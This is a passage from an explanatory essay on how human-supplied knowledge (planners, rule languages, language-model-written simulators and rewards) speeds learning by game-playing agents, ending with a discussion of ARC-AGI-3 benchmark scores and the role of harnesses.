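The random planner's results are the most surprising. Its moves contain no strategy, but following them teaches the agent how to carry out a move, and this was enough when there were no pegs. With pegs, random suggestions still helped on the hardest level but hurt on the easier ones. The bonus for following a suggestion isn't potential-based, so it can conflict with the goal of solving the puzzle.

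The two agents with planners could also read the state of the puzzle without using their cameras, so planning alone doesn't explain the differences. The board games are better evidence of the effect of planning, since all three agents received the state of the board. In tic-tac-toe, the agent without a planner needed about a million games to play convincingly, and the one with the expert planner needed about a fifth of that. In Go on a 7-by-7 board, only the agent with the expert planner made any progress, and it took around 4 million games to win 60% of the time. AlphaGo Zero, which had no arm to control, played roughly as many games against itself to reach professional level on the full-size board.

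So even with expert advice at every move, the agents still had a great deal to learn. The scores in the table come from the end of training, when the planner was still advising the agents, so the scores don't show how well these agents would play alone.

### A language for the rules of games

People can also supply the form that the rules of many games take, rather than advice for one game. Tsividis and colleagues did this with EMPA (Exploring, Modeling, Planning Agent), which learned about as fast as people in Botos and colleagues' comparison. EMPA describes a game in the Video Game Description Language, in which a short list of statements defines the kinds of object, how each kind moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and how the player wins. The language is built in, but EMPA has to learn which statements are true of the game it is playing.

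It learns them by Bayesian inference:

$$P(\text{rules} \mid \text{history}) \propto P(\text{history} \mid \text{rules})\,P(\text{rules})$$

The last factor, the prior, measures how plausible a set of rules is before play begins. Tsividis and colleagues base it on research about what infants seem to expect of objects, physics, agents and goals.

Suppose EMPA assigns equal probability to a new kind of monster chasing the player and moving at random. The monster is diagonally across from the player, so two of its four possible steps bring it closer. If it comes closer three times in a row, the probability of this is 1/8 under the random rule and 1 under the chasing rule. EMPA should then assign a probability of 8/9, or about 89%, to the chasing rule for every monster of that kind. Double DQN would have to learn the same thing from how the chasing affects the score.

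EMPA explores to gather evidence about rules that are still uncertain. For example, if it has never touched a purple block, it sets touching one as a goal, even if that earns no points. To plan, it uses its current rules to simulate the game and searches for a sequence of actions that wins.

EMPA learns quickly because of its rule language, but that language is also its main limitation. Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning*, point out that it covers only simple games in which things happen when objects collide, and that researchers generally design the possible rules separately for each group of games. EMPA's planning is also too slow for complicated games because it consults the simulator so often, and it needs someone to tell it which objects are on the screen.

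### Language models that write the simulator

Ahmed and colleagues replaced the special language with Python, which can express almost any rule. This makes the right rules harder to find, because there are far more programs to consider. Their agent, TheoryCoder, uses a language model to write the program instead of searching for it.

People still supply a good deal. For each group of games, the researchers wrote abstract actions such as "push a box into a hole", with the conditions and effects of each, and they described the starting position and goal of every level in these terms. The agent then works as follows:

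1. It takes up to ten random actions and records what happens.
2. GPT-4o reads the record and a description of the game, and writes a program that predicts the result of each basic action, such as "up".
3. A standard planner finds a sequence of abstract actions that leads to the goal.
4. A second search uses the program to turn each abstract action into basic ones.
5. If the plan fails, GPT-4o sees where its predictions were wrong and corrects the program. If there is no obvious error, the agent tries out other abstract actions to find one.

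One level of the puzzle game Baba Is You required pushing rocks into "goop", which removes both. GPT-4o first wrote that the rock disappears, but not that the goop does too. Its next correction removed the goop in the wrong circumstances, the third made an irrelevant change to a flag, and the fourth was right.

TheoryCoder solved all 39 levels of four games with 11 requests to GPT-4o. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model that had to plan each level itself, solved 22 levels with 132 requests. Counting requests favours TheoryCoder, because it can reuse a working program on the next level without a new request, while o1 must make at least one request per level. Ahmed and colleagues don't report how many steps the agents took in the games, so we can't compare these figures with those for Atari agents.

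TheoryCoder also had better hints. In Sokoban, its abstract action included the warning that no other box may get stuck, and avoiding this is the main difficulty of the game. To test whether the hints explained the difference in Baba Is You, the researchers gave o1 the correct rules and a winning high-level plan. It still failed four of the 13 levels, so worse hints evidently weren't its only problem in that game.

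All of these games take place on grids and involve no chance. *PoE-World* extends the approach to Atari. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, had a language model write hundreds of small programs instead of one large one. Each program covers one regularity, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies", and they combine as a weighted product:

$$p(o_{t+1} \mid \text{history}) \propto \prod_i p_i(o_{t+1} \mid \text{history})^{\theta_i}$$

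Suppose the player presses left while standing against a wall. One program assigns a probability of 0.8 to moving left and 0.1 each to staying still and moving right. Another assigns 0.8 to staying still and 0.1 to each of the other outcomes. If their weights $\theta_i$ are 1 and 2 respectively, the products are 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.008 for moving left, 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.064 for staying still and 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001 for moving right. Dividing by their sum gives an 11% probability of moving left, 88% of staying still and 1% of moving right. A program that doesn't apply gives every outcome the same probability, so it has no effect. Training fits the weights to the recorded play and discards programs whose weight is very low.

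The agent started with a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames, which didn't have to show good play, and then had at most 3,000 steps of its own. The Alt versions used the same kinds of objects in new arrangements. Alt Pong, for example, had three balls and three opponents.

| Agent | Pong | Pong-Alt | Montezuma's Revenge | Montezuma-Alt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
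| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model choosing each action | −20.0 | −20.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with a planner | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

The 100 points in Montezuma's Revenge are for fetching the first key, which PPO never did. In a separate count, the planner succeeded in only five of nine attempts, so the score in the table makes the agent look more reliable than it is.

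At Pong, PoE-World learned something from very little play but still lost heavily. PPO needed more than a million steps to overtake it, but PPO is a weak baseline. Some world-model agents that learn from pixels come close to a perfect score with 100,000 decisions. They need at least 25 times as much experience as PoE-World, but they play much better and nobody has to list the objects for them.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues took the objects from OCAtari. It wasn't reliable enough for their purposes, so they corrected it by hand for each game, which they say made testing all the Atari games infeasible. Their method greatly reduces the practice the agent needs, but it adds programming work that frame counts don't include.

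### Pretrained models as a source of hints

TheoryCoder and PoE-World depend on human knowledge that people wrote down for other purposes. GPT-4o was trained on a great deal of code and text about games, so it could infer from a few examples that walls block movement. Language models can provide other kinds of help in the same way.

A language model can suggest subgoals. In 2023, Yuqing Du and colleagues gave one a written description of the agent's situation, asked what might be sensible to do next, and rewarded the agent for doing it. A language model can also supply the reward function. In Eureka, from the same year, it writes the function as a program and improves it using results from the trained robot. In Motif, also from 2023, it picks the better message from each of many pairs taken from the game NetHack, and a reward function is fitted to its choices. This is the method of Christiano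 and colleagues, with a language model instead of a person making the comparisons.

These systems save people the work of writing hints, but they need the situation described in words or code, and their hints can be wrong. When a model's guess about progress is used as a potential for reward shaping, a mistake slows learning but doesn't change the best policy. A bonus for every visit to a suggested subgoal is riskier, because the agent may earn more reward by reaching that subgoal over and over than by finishing the task.

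### Unfamiliar games without instructions

The most direct way to use a pretrained model is to let it play the game. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests how well this works when the game is new. Players get no instructions and have to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the benchmark as a test of exploration, model formation, goal inference and planning without prior exposure to the tasks.

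The score rewards economy, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. For each level, it is

$$\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2\right)$$

The human baseline is the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. A system that takes twice as many actions as this person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Reasoning between actions does not lower the score, and later levels count for more. People with no preparation solved all 135 games, while every model that ARC Prize tested at the launch scored below 1%.

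Scores have risen very quickly since then. They depend a lot on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and determines what the model can remember from earlier moves.

| Model | Date | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | Official | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Official | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Official | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | OpenAI's own | 38.3% |
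| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The two September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Standard run cost $26,000. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers. Only the Standard figure is suitable for comparing models from different companies. If Astra had been equally efficient on every level, a score of 62.7% would mean it took about 26% more actions than the human reference player.

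Memory had already made a large difference in July. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, whereas OpenAI kept it and summarised old material instead of cutting it off. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a threefold gain, but 38.3% is almost five times 7.8%, so these two figures may not come from the same set of games. François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, accepted general settings available to every customer but not software written for these puzzles.

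*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), one article on a small technology site, dated 6 December, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with a provider adapter and that a team called Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. The 100% adds little to Astra's 99.9% in September. The competition result may matter more because, according to the article, the winning programs can run offline and are open to anyone.

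Knowledge of similar puzzles could explain some of Opus 5's progress. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public and could have trained it on puzzles of this kind, though nobody has shown that it did. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It stated the hidden rules of one game with familiar mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. ARC Prize credits better reasoning, and both explanations could be true.

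Knowledge that people build into the harness transfers less well. In a test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game using software written for that game, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The Decoder concludes that reading the screen did not limit the model's performance.

ARC-AGI-3 therefore provides little evidence about learning from pixels. A program can read each screen as a grid of numbers representing colours, and the models learned to recognise shapes and patterns long before the test. The results are further evidence that trained networks can learn a new game about as fast as people, but these networks started with an enormous amount of human knowledge from text and images instead of hand-written rules.

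### Knowing the rules does not settle the goal

Almost all of these systems were given their goals. The Sokoban planner had a built-in definition of a solution, and Ahmed and colleagues wrote down the goal of each level. PoE-World takes the reward function as given. Better knowledge of the rules helps such an agent reach its goal sooner, whatever the goal is.

ARC-AGI-3 is different because the player has to infer the goal. But each game's designer chose a correct answer, and the end of a level confirms that the player found it, whereas a robot clearing somebody's table gets no such signal.

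Pretrained models could still help here, since their training text includes a great deal about what people want. A language model would probably predict that a robot should pick up a cup by its handle, which took Tian and colleagues' robot 20 rankings to learn. This would be a good start for most users, but it is a prediction about people in general, so someone who wants the cup held differently would still have to say so.

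The choice of concepts raises a similar problem. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that people can disagree about the right abstractions for a game and that no single set is correct. In a game, we can at least choose the set that lets the agent win soonest. We can't use speed to choose concepts for describing what somebody cares about, and two people who want different things from the same robot may need different concepts to describe what they want.
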